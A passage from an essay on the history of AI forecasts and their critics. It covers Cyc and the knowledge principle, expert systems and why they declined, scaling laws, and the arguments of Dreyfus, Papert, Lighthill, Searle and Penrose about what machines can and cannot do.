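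Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck had already turned the principle into a forecast about world power in *The Fifth Generation* (1983), a book for the general public. They argued that the wealth of nations would come to depend on knowledge, that machines that could reason with it would transform the economy, and that the United States would lose its lead in computing unless it responded to Japan. Japan's government had begun a ten-year programme in 1982 to build "fifth-generation" computers for logical inference. Its planners set targets that anyone could check, including hundreds of millions of logical inferences per second and a translation system with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy. When the programme ended in 1992, its engineers had built fast parallel machines for logical inference, but nothing that could translate or converse as the planners had hoped.

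A believer in the knowledge principle could easily explain this failure by saying that the machines had too little knowledge. Lenat and Feigenbaum had already explained other failures this way. Lenat's programs AM and Eurisko made discoveries in mathematics and other fields for a while, then stopped. Lenat and Feigenbaum attributed this to the small amount of knowledge the programs started with, and thought the methods were probably adequate. They also said that expert systems gave absurd answers outside their specialities because they lacked general knowledge, and that engineers could not join hundreds of them into one large system because that too would take general knowledge. Each explanation is plausible by itself. But Lenat and Feigenbaum also counted methods and strategies of reasoning as "just pieces of knowledge", so even a program that succeeded through better reasoning would have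 confirmed the principle. Since any success could be attributed to enough knowledge and any failure to too little, the principle could be tested only if it specified how much was enough.

### Cyc

Lenat and Feigenbaum did give such a statement. They estimated that under a million frames, or structured entries for concepts, would bring a significant gain in performance, and that writing them would take about 200 person-years, $50 million and a decade. Lenat had begun the project, called Cyc, in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium that American companies had formed in response to Japan's programme. Cyc's staff went through encyclopedia articles and wrote down what the writers had assumed every reader knew, for example that people have to be awake to eat. Once the program had enough of this knowledge, it was supposed to learn the rest by reading, and later by doing its own research. Lenat and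 Feigenbaum thought the hand-coding and reading stages might take about a decade each and end in a system with human breadth and depth of knowledge.

Eight years later, in *CYC*, Lenat (1995) reported that his staff had entered about a million axioms by hand, using about 100,000 concepts. He wrote that he had expected this much knowledge to let Cyc start learning from text in the mid-1990s. He now described the program as "moving toward the transition point" and had very high hopes for the next ten years. He also called the precise number of assertions a red herring, because one general rule can replace a million particular ones. That is true, but without a number, outsiders could not say that Cyc had enough knowledge and still did not learn. In 2001 Lenat predicted that Cyc would have 100 million assertions by 2007, which he now thought was about what a typical person knows.

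Lenat's colleagues were still adding knowledge to Cyc by hand when they began selling it widely in 2016. One of them told MIT Technology Review that they interviewed specialists and read a customer's documents (*An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work*, 2016), which is how engineers had built expert systems in the 1980s. *Cyc*, Liu's history of the project, finds no evidence of general intelligence after 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years. The project took ten times the labour and four times the money forecast in 1987.

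Cyc has had defenders, including Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued for combining neural networks with symbols. He wrote in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023* that Lenat was the first to try really hard to make symbolic AI work. Lenat wrote in 1995 that he had started with little chance of success, and in *Doug Lenat*, a profile subtitled "a twenty year bet", he spoke of a 2 to 10% chance of dramatically affecting the world. Failing at such odds is no disgrace, but the company published no systematic evaluation of what Cyc could do, so it was hard for anyone else to tell when the project had failed.

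LLMs later provided a better test of Lenat and Feigenbaum's position than Cyc itself. They had held that learning could not supply the initial mass of knowledge, so people would have to write it by hand. Lenat's 1995 article gives the example of "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", in which a reader has to know that "they" means the police. He wrote that statistics about which words occur together do not resolve such questions. LLMs, which learn from the statistics of text, now resolve them routinely, without anyone first writing a million axioms for them. LLMs also contain a vast amount of knowledge about the world, so the view that intelligence takes a great deal of knowledge has survived, but the claim that people had to write the initial knowledge by hand failed.

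### What the critics said would go wrong

John McCarthy was one of the founders of symbolic AI, not an outsider, but his criticism of expert systems explained how they fail. *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) called them brittle, meaning that they were hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually did not recognise their own limits. His example was a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines. MYCIN, a medical expert system, would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died long before from the untreated diarrhoea. MYCIN had no concept of illness or death, only of bacteria, symptoms, tests, infection sites and treatments. It also never compared patients, so making it learn from experience would have been difficult.

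When a listener suggested that the need for common sense was obvious, McCarthy replied that it was not a truism, because MYCIN and chess programs did useful things without any. The doctor using MYCIN was supposed to supply the common sense, and McCarthy thought it unclear whether the program needed some too. His diagnosis held up well. Doctors never adopted MYCIN for routine use, although the specialists he asked gave varying reasons, and Lenat and Feigenbaum accepted that expert systems were brittle. They imagined a skin-disease program that diagnoses measles in a car with reddish spots. Their remedy was to add more facts, while McCarthy thought that researchers also had to work out how to express common sense in logic and reason with it. The failures of existing programs were consistent with both remedies, so they did not show which was right.

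Another objection was that the rules were expensive to keep up to date. Polit thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system, and DEC's engineers needed about a year and much help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain XCON themselves. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, reported that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year, or about 60 a week. Each new rule can also affect what the old ones do. Among 750 rules there are about 281,000 pairs that might interact, and among 6,200 there are 19 million, though most pairs never do. DEC eventually designed a new programming language and rewrote the system in it. Wright (1993) still called maintenance the most serious drawback of R1's rules. This objection was specific enough to predict that expert systems would do worst when they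 were large and their subjects changed quickly.

In *Mind over Machine* (1986), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of symbolic AI since 1965, and his brother Stuart, a specialist in operations research, made the more fundamental objection that only beginners follow rules. With experience, they argued, people recognise situations as similar to earlier ones and respond without working anything out. An expert who has to state rules therefore falls back on what beginners learn, so a program built from these rules may become competent but will not become expert. In one of their demonstrations, a chess master added up numbers read aloud at about one per second while playing at five seconds a move, and still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This suggests that he didn't need conscious calculation to play well, though they tested only one player.

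MYCIN's scores are a problem for the Dreyfus brothers' critique. They pointed out that the raters had accepted only 70% of its treatments, but by the same measure the Stanford specialists averaged 44%. A program can evidently match experts on some tasks without thinking as they do. The cases came as written summaries, though, so someone had already examined the patient and decided what to write down. The brothers' account of expertise was better at explaining why it was so hard to get rules out of specialists. Software Memories' *AI memories*, a recollection of the industry, likewise lists the assumption that the rules already existed in experts' heads among the technical causes of the industry's failure. The brothers' account also fits the later success of neural networks, which learn from examples without anyone having to state a rule.

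### The collapse of the market, and what remained

Gill's *Early Expert-Systems* (1995) described the industry after the boom. Many vendors had failed or reorganised, large companies had cut back, and the market was about a tenth of the $4 billion that forecasters had predicted. Some of these losses had little to do with the rule-based approach. Many developers had used LISP machines, expensive computers designed to run the LISP language. By 1987 ordinary workstations could run LISP well enough for much less money, and sales of LISP machines collapsed. The collapse ruined their makers, but it is not evidence against expert systems, which could run on the cheaper workstations.

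The fate of the systems is better evidence. Gill found that most of the early ones he examined fell out of use between 1987 and 1992, while about a third continued to thrive. Systems were abandoned mainly because users did not accept them, their developers left, the handover to maintenance went badly or the company's priorities changed. Most of the abandoned systems had not missed their technical or economic goals. Gill classed the causes as managerial, but two of them also fit the critics' technical diagnosis, because a system with thousands of interacting rules is hard to hand over and suffers more than most when the people who understand it leave.

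The promoters' best reply is that narrow expert systems worked and many companies kept them. The trade newsletter Expert Systems Strategies reported that buyers, as distinct from vendors, had grown steadily more confident over three years because they had built a few systems and found that the technology worked. Companies used such systems to grant credit, price airline tickets and maintain equipment, and the core software is still in use under the name "rules engine". Anyone who had said that rule-based programs would never be useful was wrong. But their success supports a much smaller claim than the one in *The Fifth Generation*. A program that checks computer orders successfully is not evidence that a larger set of rules would have produced general intelligence.

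### More knowledge, and more data and compute

Lenat and Feigenbaum mocked the hope that learning could replace hand-written knowledge with the line "If only our neural net were big enough." Many AI researchers now expect bigger networks, with more data and computing power, to overcome the failures of current ones. Unless they specify how much bigger, their claim has the same form as the knowledge principle. No failure can count against it, because a larger model is always possible.

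Published scaling laws are more exposed to refutation. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models of different sizes and measured the loss, a number that is lower the better a model predicts text it has not seen. When they allocated computing power well, the loss followed a simple curve:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C is the computing power used in training and C₀ is a constant fitted to the measurements. Ten times as much computing power multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, so the loss falls by about 11%. A large new model trained with that increase would have contradicted the formula if its loss had fallen by only 2%.

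According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss before it had the result, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Researchers have also revised the laws in a way that Lakatos would have called progressive. Kaplan and colleagues had advised using most additional computing power to train larger models. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) concluded from new measurements that developers should increase the amount of training text as fast as model size. This implied that a smaller model trained on more text would beat DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion adjustable weights, with the same computing power. They trained a model with 70 billion weights, and it outperformed Gopher.

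Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that all existing programs knew so little that their learning curves were nearly flat, and that learning would accelerate only once a program knew much more. If so, years without visible progress are to be expected before success and cannot count against the theory. A scaling law, by contrast, predicts measurable improvement at every step, so a plateau would immediately count against it.

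A scaling law for loss does not predict when a model will gain a particular ability. OpenAI's researchers also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, but reported that some abilities remained hard to predict. Someone who says that scale will give LLMs sound judgement, for example, cannot derive this from the loss curve alone. They would have to name a test of judgement and the score they expect with a given amount of computing power.

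## Mechanism: a philosopher's diagnosis of symbolic AI

Hubert Dreyfus had been predicting trouble for symbolic AI for two decades by the time he and his brother criticised expert systems. Unlike most critics of the field, he offered a mechanism, meaning a cause of the alleged failure specific enough to imply when the failure will appear and what would remove it. Much of his diagnosis was right, but he drew a badly wrong conclusion from it and mocked the people he needed to persuade. This makes his case a hard test of whether a field can recognise a good outside critic in time.

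### The report for RAND

In 1964 Dreyfus, who had just submitted his doctoral thesis in philosophy, spent the summer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. According to Brey (2001), RAND recruited him through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there, to evaluate the AI research of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) compared AI researchers to alchemists, who had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold.

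Dreyfus began with four predictions that Simon had made in 1957. Simon had said that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, computers would prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. With two years to go, Dreyfus compared these predictions with the published results. He also checked other people's praise, such as one reviewer's claim that a geometry program had found a proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus found that the theorem was an elementary one about isosceles triangles and that historians attributed the proof to Pappus, who lived around AD 300.

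In four areas of research, he argued, early results had raised hopes that later work did not fulfil:

| Area | Early results | The situation as Dreyfus saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Games | A checkers program beat a former Connecticut champion | Chess programs played badly, and one had lost to a ten-year-old beginner |
| Problem solving | A program proved 38 of 52 theorems from a logic textbook | Newell admitted in 1962 that most problems in organising such programs remained unsolved |
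| Translation | A mechanical dictionary worked in 1954 | Five US agencies had spent about $16 million without getting good automatic translation |
| Pattern recognition | Programs read hand-sent Morse code and hand-printed letters | Programmers still had to choose most of the features that the programs looked for |

The last row fits the pattern poorly, since Dreyfus wrote that pattern recognition had no simple early successes. The cycle is also weak evidence by itself, because work in a young field often slows down when the easy problems run out, and it may speed up again. Dreyfus had to explain these difficulties to show that they would last.

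### What people could do and programs could not

His explanation was that people handle information in ways that programs did not, and that the early successes came from tasks that don't require those ways.

In chess, programs lacked the ability to use the context of the whole board without examining it piece by piece. A player has about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so looking six turns ahead means considering 30⁶, or 729 million, sequences. Programs therefore used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to discard most moves, and sometimes discarded the best one. Good players consider fewer than a hundred positions. Dreyfus pointed to a transcript of a player thinking aloud, which begins "Again I notice that one of his pieces is not defended." The player calculates only after noticing this. Simon assumed that an unconscious search came first, but Dreyfus asked why people who could search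 so well unconsciously would ever switch to slow conscious calculation. He thought that cues at the edge of attention make one part of the board look promising.

This implies that programs will do well at games where they can search enough of the possibilities, and badly where they need overall judgement to narrow the search. The order in which computers overtook people fits this well. Checkers, with about seven legal moves per position, fell first, then chess in 1997. Go has about 250 legal moves per position, and the best programs were no better than strong amateurs until DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. AlphaGo used neural networks to judge positions and suggest moves.

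Dreyfus argued that problem-solving programs could not tell the essential from the inessential. Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw had written a program that planned proofs in logic. It first solved a simplified version of the problem, using only the rules that make large changes to a formula, and then filled in the details. But the researchers had decided which eight of the twelve rules were essential and which four were not. Dreyfus argued that they had done the part that took insight themselves, before the program ran. A second program could sort the rules for the first, but it would need its own criterion of what mattered, and so on without end. He therefore expected such programs to fail on problems that nobody had prepared for them. This happened in the 1970s, when researchers trying to write programs that understood children's stories could not give them the common sense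 of a four-year-old. Cyc's builders later spent decades supplying common sense by hand.

Dreyfus argued that translation programs lacked the ability to tolerate ambiguity, which people reduce only as far as a situation requires. "Stand near me" means one distance to a child in a crowd and another to a fellow scientist at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. Dreyfus also used the sentence "The box was in the pen", an example from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a disillusioned translation researcher. If a child has been looking for a toy box, readers know that the pen is a playpen, because a box doesn't fit into a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no imaginable program could work this out, and he called the idea of supplying a computer with a universal encyclopedia "utterly chimerical". Dreyfus concluded that larger dictionaries and better grammars would not produce good translation.

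He was right about that. In 1966 a committee advising the US government saw no immediate prospect of useful machine translation, and most of the funding stopped. Translation improved greatly when programs began to learn from large collections of translated text, and LLMs now interpret Bar-Hillel's sentence correctly. Dreyfus had identified this remedy, writing that the only way to make a computer understand a natural language was to program it to learn about the world. But he ruled it out, arguing that learning a language already requires the abilities that programs lacked.

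Recognising complex patterns, such as faces, required all of these abilities at once, and Dreyfus thought that further progress in the other three areas would have to wait for a breakthrough in pattern recognition. Chess programs advanced without one, but the rest of the prediction was one of his best and came true half a century later. After deep networks that learned their own features won the ImageNet contest in 2012, researchers used similar networks to transform translation and master Go.

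### From a diagnosis to a boundary

The RAND paper contains a diagnosis of rule-based programs, a forecast that progress would stall, and a conclusion about what digital computers can do. The diagnosis held up best. Hand-written rules did turn out to be a poor way to capture relevance, context and common sense.

The forecast held for some years in some areas. None of Simon's predictions came true by their deadlines. In 1967 Marvin Minsky expected the problem of creating AI to be "substantially solved" within a generation, but in 1982 he called it "one of the hardest science has ever undertaken". But in chess, the forecast failed within two years.

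The conclusion failed altogether. Dreyfus sorted intelligent activities by how far a digital computer could go in them:

- Simple associations, such as looking words up in a dictionary, were suitable for computers.
- Simple formal systems, such as tic-tac-toe and checkers, were suitable too.
- Complex formal systems, such as chess and Go, were suitable only to a small extent.
- Activities without formal rules, such as everyday language, were out of reach.

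He wrote that the slowdown suggested "the boundary may be near", and twenty pages later that current difficulties suggested "the boundary is near". When asked what researchers could do now, he answered, "Nothing directly toward building machines which will be intelligent." In the long run, he said, they would need non-digital machines.

Dreyfus accepted the objection that the brain obeys the laws of physics, so a digital computer could in principle simulate it and produce the same behaviour. But he replied that nobody knew the equations and that solving them would take too long. This left him with two options, an impossibly detailed simulation of the brain or explicit rules for each task. Rosenblatt had already tried a third in 1958, when he simulated a perceptron on a digital computer. Every step of such a simulation is exact arithmetic, but no programmer writes a rule describing what a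 square looks like. The simulated perceptron was far too weak to show that the approach would work for language, but it shows that Dreyfus's list was incomplete when he wrote it.

### Papert's reply

Papert, who was then preparing *Perceptrons* with Minsky, replied to Dreyfus in an MIT memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He separated the claim that computers have some limit from the claims that AI was stagnating and that the limit was close. He wrote that any machine has limits, but that this matters to researchers only if someone can say where they are.

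Several of Papert's objections are decisive. Dreyfus had argued that a computer cannot interpret a sentence because the meaning of each word depends on the meanings of the others, so the computer would have to settle every word before it could settle any. Papert replied that by this reasoning nobody could solve the equations x + y = 101 and x − y = 99, since each unknown depends on the other. The equations do have a solution, x = 100 and y = 1, so mutual dependence doesn't make a problem impossible, though it can make it hard.

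Dreyfus had also argued that a machine betting on horses can't consider every relevant fact, such as whether a horse is allergic to goldenrod, and will therefore sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Papert pointed out that people can't consider every fact either. He called Dreyfus's mistake the "superhuman human fallacy", because Dreyfus was comparing machines with a person who never overlooks anything.

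Papert was also right to complain that Dreyfus ignored quantities. Dreyfus had written that a checkers program could explore all possibilities as many as twenty moves deep. Even with only five legal moves per position, there are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, twenty-move sequences. A computer that examined one every microsecond would take about three years to choose a move. More importantly, Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from the small machines of the first decade. Papert asked whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do better. Computers with that much more capacity did do better, though largely by using the kind of neural networks that he and Minsky were about to call sterile.

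Papert's charge that Dreyfus relied on outdated work is only partly fair. Many of the sources came from an anthology published in 1963, but Dreyfus had also read recent RAND memoranda in which Newell discussed the weaknesses of his own programs. Papert's confidence that there was "no stagnation" looked much worse ten years later. He thought intelligence depended mainly on large amounts of knowledge, and that the main obstacles were therefore a lack of money and talented people. Cyc later had plenty of both and still fell short. Papert showed that many of Dreyfus's arguments were bad, but that leaves open whether the programs had the weakness Dreyfus described.

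### The chess match

The best-known episode of the dispute is a chess game. In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and Dreyfus lost. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game with a line from Dreyfus's paper as the only comment: "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact about 1965, not making a prediction.

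Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT still can't do (but we might do with it)*, compared later accounts of Dreyfus's claims about chess with what he wrote. By 1997 *Newsweek* was reporting that Dreyfus had said no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old. He had written that one program lost to one ten-year-old in October 1960. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said in 2017 that Dreyfus had claimed computers would never play good chess, which isn't in Dreyfus's paper either. On television in 1997, the day after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, Dreyfus said he had held from the beginning that a computer could in principle play at that level.

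Dreyfus's defence is accurate but generous to himself. The paper says that a computer could in principle calculate every line of play, but it also lists chess under "uncomputable games" and says that significant developments in such areas must await an entirely different sort of computer. Dreyfus had never said how well a program would have to play to count as a significant development, and Papert had seen the problem with this in 1968. If Mac Hack was a significant development, the forecast had failed. If it wasn't, the limit on what computers could do lay above the level at which most people play chess, and researchers who hoped to reach ordinary human ability were not deluding themselves.

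Martin and Williams also identify the gap in his reasoning about chess. He considered searching every line of play, finding a mathematical shortcut, and writing down experts' heuristics, and thought none would work in practice. He overlooked that a program could use records of the moves experts had played, without anyone explaining why they played them. Deep Blue consulted 700,000 grandmaster games, and Martin and Williams see it as a forerunner of ChatGPT.

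Deep Blue is a weak example because it relied mainly on examining around 200 million positions a second. DeepMind's AlphaZero is a better one, although it used no human games. In 2017 it learned chess by playing against itself and then beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, while examining about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. It could examine fewer because its neural network picked out the promising moves. Dreyfus was right that strong play could come from something other than enormous searches and hand-written heuristics, but a digital computer could play that way.

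### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

James Lighthill, another outsider, gave a simpler mechanism. He was a professor of applied mathematics at Cambridge, and Britain's Science Research Council asked him for an independent view of AI. His survey, published with replies from specialists in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), described how the field looked to "a lay person after two months" of reading and talking to researchers. He divided it into advanced automation, computer models of the nervous system, and a bridge between them that consisted mainly of building robots. He found respectable progress in the first two, but thought the bridge had been even more disappointing than the rest and lacked a good reason to exist. British academics and funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade.

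The mechanism was the combinatorial explosion, the growth in the number of possibilities with each further step a program considers. According to an encyclopedia article on the *Lighthill report*, the argument was that general methods soon take impractically long, so each problem needs detailed heuristics of its own. This is easier to test than Dreyfus's account of human abilities, because anyone who knows the number of options at each step and the number of steps can calculate roughly where a program that tries everything will fail. The argument also implies that reducing the number of options would help.

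The diagnosis held up well against the general problem solvers of the time. It also fits the expert systems that followed, which worked because their rules were specific to one subject. But it doesn't set a fixed limit. Alpha-beta pruning, which programmers already used in the 1960s, skips moves that cannot affect the final choice. Once a program finds one reply that makes a move worse than an alternative, it needn't examine the other replies to that move. In the best case, this reduces the 729 million sequences of six turns in chess to about 54,000 without changing the result. The number still grows exponentially, but the program can look about twice as far ahead in the same time. Faster chips extended the search further, and learned judgement let AlphaGo and AlphaZero ignore most of the possibilities.

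Lighthill expected that within 25 years automation would become ordinary engineering, models of the nervous system would merge with psychology and neurobiology, and researchers would abandon the work meant to bridge the two. He classed neural networks as models of the nervous system, and thought the problems of automating a task need not resemble those of studying how the brain does it. He was right about the combinatorial explosion, but he did not expect the remedy to come from neural networks. They later became the dominant method for speech recognition, translation and handwriting recognition, all of which he had listed under automation.

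### Could readers have known in 1965?

Armstrong and colleagues judged that Dreyfus was often "right for the right reasons", for example about ambiguity. They also thought people in 1965 had good grounds to doubt him, because he had no expertise in AI, contradicted the experts dogmatically, and supported his claims about minds and machines mainly with his own judgement. They saw weak reasons to believe him in his apparent familiarity with the field's work and in the fact that most of his claims about human thinking were at least partly falsifiable.

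Armstrong and colleagues compare Dreyfus with the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop. In 1955 John McCarthy, Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed that ten people spend two months studying how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems and improve themselves. They expected a significant advance on at least one of these. All four had done important work on computing or related theory, and their plan divided the problem sensibly. Armstrong and colleagues write that, by all reasonable measures, the organisers' predictions "should have been much more reliable" than those of Dreyfus, "and yet reality was completely opposite".

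The comparison makes Dreyfus look somewhat better than he should. He wrote about ten years later, with a decade of results that the Dartmouth group didn't have, and his prediction about digital computers was at least as wrong as theirs. But the experts of 1965 had the same results, and they could see that Simon's predictions were behind schedule without trusting a philosopher's theory of the mind. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that these experts should have become less certain and watched whether the cycle of success and stalling continued. Dreyfus's tone made this less likely. The historian Daniel Crevier, whom the paper quotes, thought that researchers might have acted on some of Dreyfus's points much earlier if he had been less aggressive.

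### Neural networks and language models

In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) said that symbolic AI had become a degenerating research programme in Lakatos's sense, though he acknowledged that nobody had proved it impossible. He described his work since 1965 as "a repeatedly revised attempt to justify my intuition", which he had formed by reading Martin Heidegger, Maurice Merleau-Ponty and Ludwig Wittgenstein. At first he argued that people's sense of relevance depends on the whole situation. By 1979 he argued that common sense is largely a skill, like riding a bicycle, and that nobody could turn it into a list of facts. When critics asked what could produce intelligence if symbols and rules did not, Dreyfus and his brother suggested that the brain might store something like holograms of past situations, an idea Dreyfus later called vague and implausible.

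The revival of neural networks gave Dreyfus a better answer, since they learn from examples and not from rules. He therefore exempted computers that simulate such networks from his critique of symbolic AI. These were ordinary digital computers, which in 1965 he had called the wrong kind of machine. In effect, he gave up that conclusion and kept the diagnosis. He presented the result as a coherent position that had predicted the decline of symbolic AI. This is fair for symbolic AI, but his position on digital computers had changed.

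Part of his critique still applied to networks, namely his view that people's bodies, needs and interests determine what is relevant to them. LLMs have no human body and no hunger, yet they can tell which meaning of "pen" a story requires and which details of a question matter. If the claim was that no machine could judge relevance without a body and needs like ours, LLMs are a counterexample.

A defender could reply, in the spirit of Martin and Williams, that people with bodies wrote the text from which LLMs learn, so the models acquire from it a sense of relevance they could not have developed alone. This may be true, but it is a much weaker claim, because it no longer implies a limit on what a machine can do with enough human writing. It still implies that LLMs are weakest at skills people rarely put into words, such as judging by touch whether a knot will hold. It would lose support if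 models trained only on text acquired those skills too.

LLMs are clearer evidence for Dreyfus's diagnosis of rule-based programs than anything he lived to see. Nobody wrote down rules for how they interpret an ambiguous sentence, and researchers have trouble extracting such rules from the trained models. In a table in the 1965 paper, Dreyfus listed everyday language among the activities people learn from examples, and he entered "None" for the kind of program that could handle them.

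## Arguments in principle: understanding, meaning and mathematical insight

Dreyfus pointed to things that programs could not do, so a program that did them counted against him. Other critics have argued from the nature of computer programs that no program can understand anything. These arguments are often called unfalsifiable, which is truer of some than of others. John Searle allowed for machines that behave exactly like people, so no behavior could count against his argument. Roger Penrose, and later Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, went further and named things that machines would be unable to do, many of which machines have since done.

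### The Chinese Room

In 1980 Searle, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, imagined himself locked in a room with a set of instructions. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, which he can't read. He looks up the characters by their shapes and passes back the characters the instructions specify. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running the instructions as a program would do only what he does, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. He was arguing against "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program literally has mental states.

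Armstrong and colleagues found four assumptions in the argument. Each has met an objection:

1. The room has all the relevant properties of a computer running the program. But it is absurdly slow. An LLM with 70 billion weights performs about 140 billion arithmetic operations for each word or part of a word, and a person doing one per second would need more than 4,000 years.
2. Intuitions about the room are therefore a good guide to programs. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland replied with a man who waves a magnet in a dark room. He sees no glow and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. It does, but he is waving far too slowly to produce any that he can see.
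3. The room manipulates symbols without understanding them. According to the "systems reply", Searle is only one part of the room, and the whole system understands Chinese. He answered that he could memorise the instructions and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand.
4. People do more than manipulate symbols. One of Armstrong and colleagues suspects that they don't, and that evolution simply selected brains whose symbols correspond to things in the world.

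The third objection seems the strongest to many philosophers, but neither side can support its position with anything a computer has done. Searle assumed from the start that the computer answers perfectly, so no performance can refute him. Anyone who cites his argument as a reason to expect LLMs to fail at some task has misread it, because it is a thesis about minds.

Searle also complains in his paper about the AI of his day, including McCarthy's remark that even thermostats can have beliefs. Armstrong and colleagues point out that such errors should be irrelevant to a pure thought experiment. They extracted three predictions from these complaints and the intuitions behind them. The first is that philosophical work on symbols and meaning may help AI designers, which rules nothing out. The second is that supporters of symbolic AI were wrong to credit simple programs with understanding and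 that their approach would not succeed. The third is that, all else being equal, a project using brain-like components is more likely to succeed than one that copies only the functions of the mind. In 2014 they considered the first two correct and thought it was too early to judge the third.

The second prediction did come true, but Dreyfus deserves more credit for it than Searle. Searle's argument applies to every program, including a neural network simulated on a digital computer, so it is equally compatible with one kind of program failing and another succeeding.

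To get the third prediction, Armstrong and colleagues had to assume that understanding is harder to simulate for a machine that lacks it. A Turing test run by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen in 2025 counts against that assumption. Judges held five-minute conversations with a person and a program at the same time. When the researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which runs on ordinary chips, to play a particular kind of person, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. But nobody has spent comparable sums on brain-like hardware, so all else was far from equal.

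None of this applies to Searle's argument, which doesn't need the added assumption. He said explicitly that a computer could show all the behaviour of a human being without understanding. For the same reason, his supporters can't count the decline of symbolic AI as a success for the Chinese Room.

### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician's mind

Penrose, a mathematical physicist at Oxford, thought he could show more than Searle had. He built on Lucas's argument that a mathematician can recognise that a machine's Gödel sentence is true, but the machine can't. Let F be a formal system, a set of axioms and mechanical rules of proof, that is strong enough for arithmetic and never leads to a contradiction. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that F cannot prove its own Gödel sentence, G(F), although G(F) is true.

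Penrose developed this in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, reconstructed the main argument of the second book. With its conclusion written out, it has four steps:

1. We know that our mathematical reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths.
2. We know that F captures our reasoning.
3. So we know that F is sound, and therefore that G(F) is true.
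4. But F cannot prove G(F), so F does not capture our reasoning after all.

Chalmers thought the second step had little support. If our reasoning is equivalent to some program, we have no reason to think we could work out which one by reflection. Penrose's fallback was that if someone showed us F, we could check that its axioms were true and its rules valid. Chalmers replied that F might be a neural network, or a simulation of a whole brain, that takes in a statement and outputs "yes" or "no". Logicians can convert such a program into axioms and rules, but the rules may be as complicated as the network, in which case nobody could tell by inspection whether they were valid.

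Alan Turing had already found a weakness in the first step. Mathematicians make mistakes, so a program that reasons as they do need not be sound. Penrose (1996), replying to his critics, said that mathematicians can correct their mistakes against a common standard and that his argument concerned what they could establish in principle. This idealisation is reasonable, but it means the argument is no longer about what real mathematicians do.

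A second argument in the same book does not require us to know which system we are. Suppose I am F. Since I am sound, F is sound, and so is F′, which is F with the added statement "I am F". Then G(F′) is true, but F′ cannot prove it. Yet I have just worked it out using only F and the assumption that I am F, so I am not F. Chalmers found this version more challenging and saw no quick refutation. He eventually blamed the assumption that we know we are sound, because it leads to a contradiction even without F. Someone who is certain of believing nothing false can consider the sentence G, "I do not believe G." Believing G would make it false, so this person concludes that they don't believe it. But that conclusion is G, so they now believe it after all.

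Penrose answered that such certainty is harmless if it covers only statements that a given computation never halts. "I do not believe G" isn't such a statement. His answer shows that a limited trust in oneself can be consistent, but not that human mathematicians have the kind of trust his argument needs. Most philosophers and logicians who have examined the argument reject it.

### What Penrose said machines would be unable to do

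Penrose distinguished two views that deny consciousness to computers. On the first, which is close to Searle's, a computer could simulate everything the brain does, but the simulation would not be aware of anything. On the second, Penrose's own, a computer could not even simulate the brain properly, because the brain uses physical processes that no computation can reproduce. If Penrose is right, there ought to be something people can do that computers can't.

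*Between The Motion And The Act* (Maudlin, 1995) collected passages from *Shadows of the Mind* on what this might be. In one, Penrose wrote that a robot's lack of consciousness "ought ultimately to reveal itself, after a sufficiently long interrogation". In another, he denied that his argument made it impossible to simulate mathematicians' output, since a computer might get everything right by chance, though the odds against it were enormous. Penrose was more definite in his 1996 reply, where he expected that sensitive enough questions would in most cases cause a computer without understanding to "eventually be found out".

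"Eventually" makes this hard to refute, because an interrogator can always ask for more time. But Penrose also gave an example in *Shadows of the Mind*, a dialogue with a robot that is slightly better at mathematics than any human being. He wrote it as a reductio ad absurdum, assuming that the methods of AI could lead to an intelligent robot mathematician in order to derive a contradiction. He said in 1996 that he did not believe a computer-controlled robot could manage even this robot's "easy-flowing intelligent-sounding dialogue". His argument also covers robots built with artificial neural networks and other methods of learning, so it applies to LLMs.

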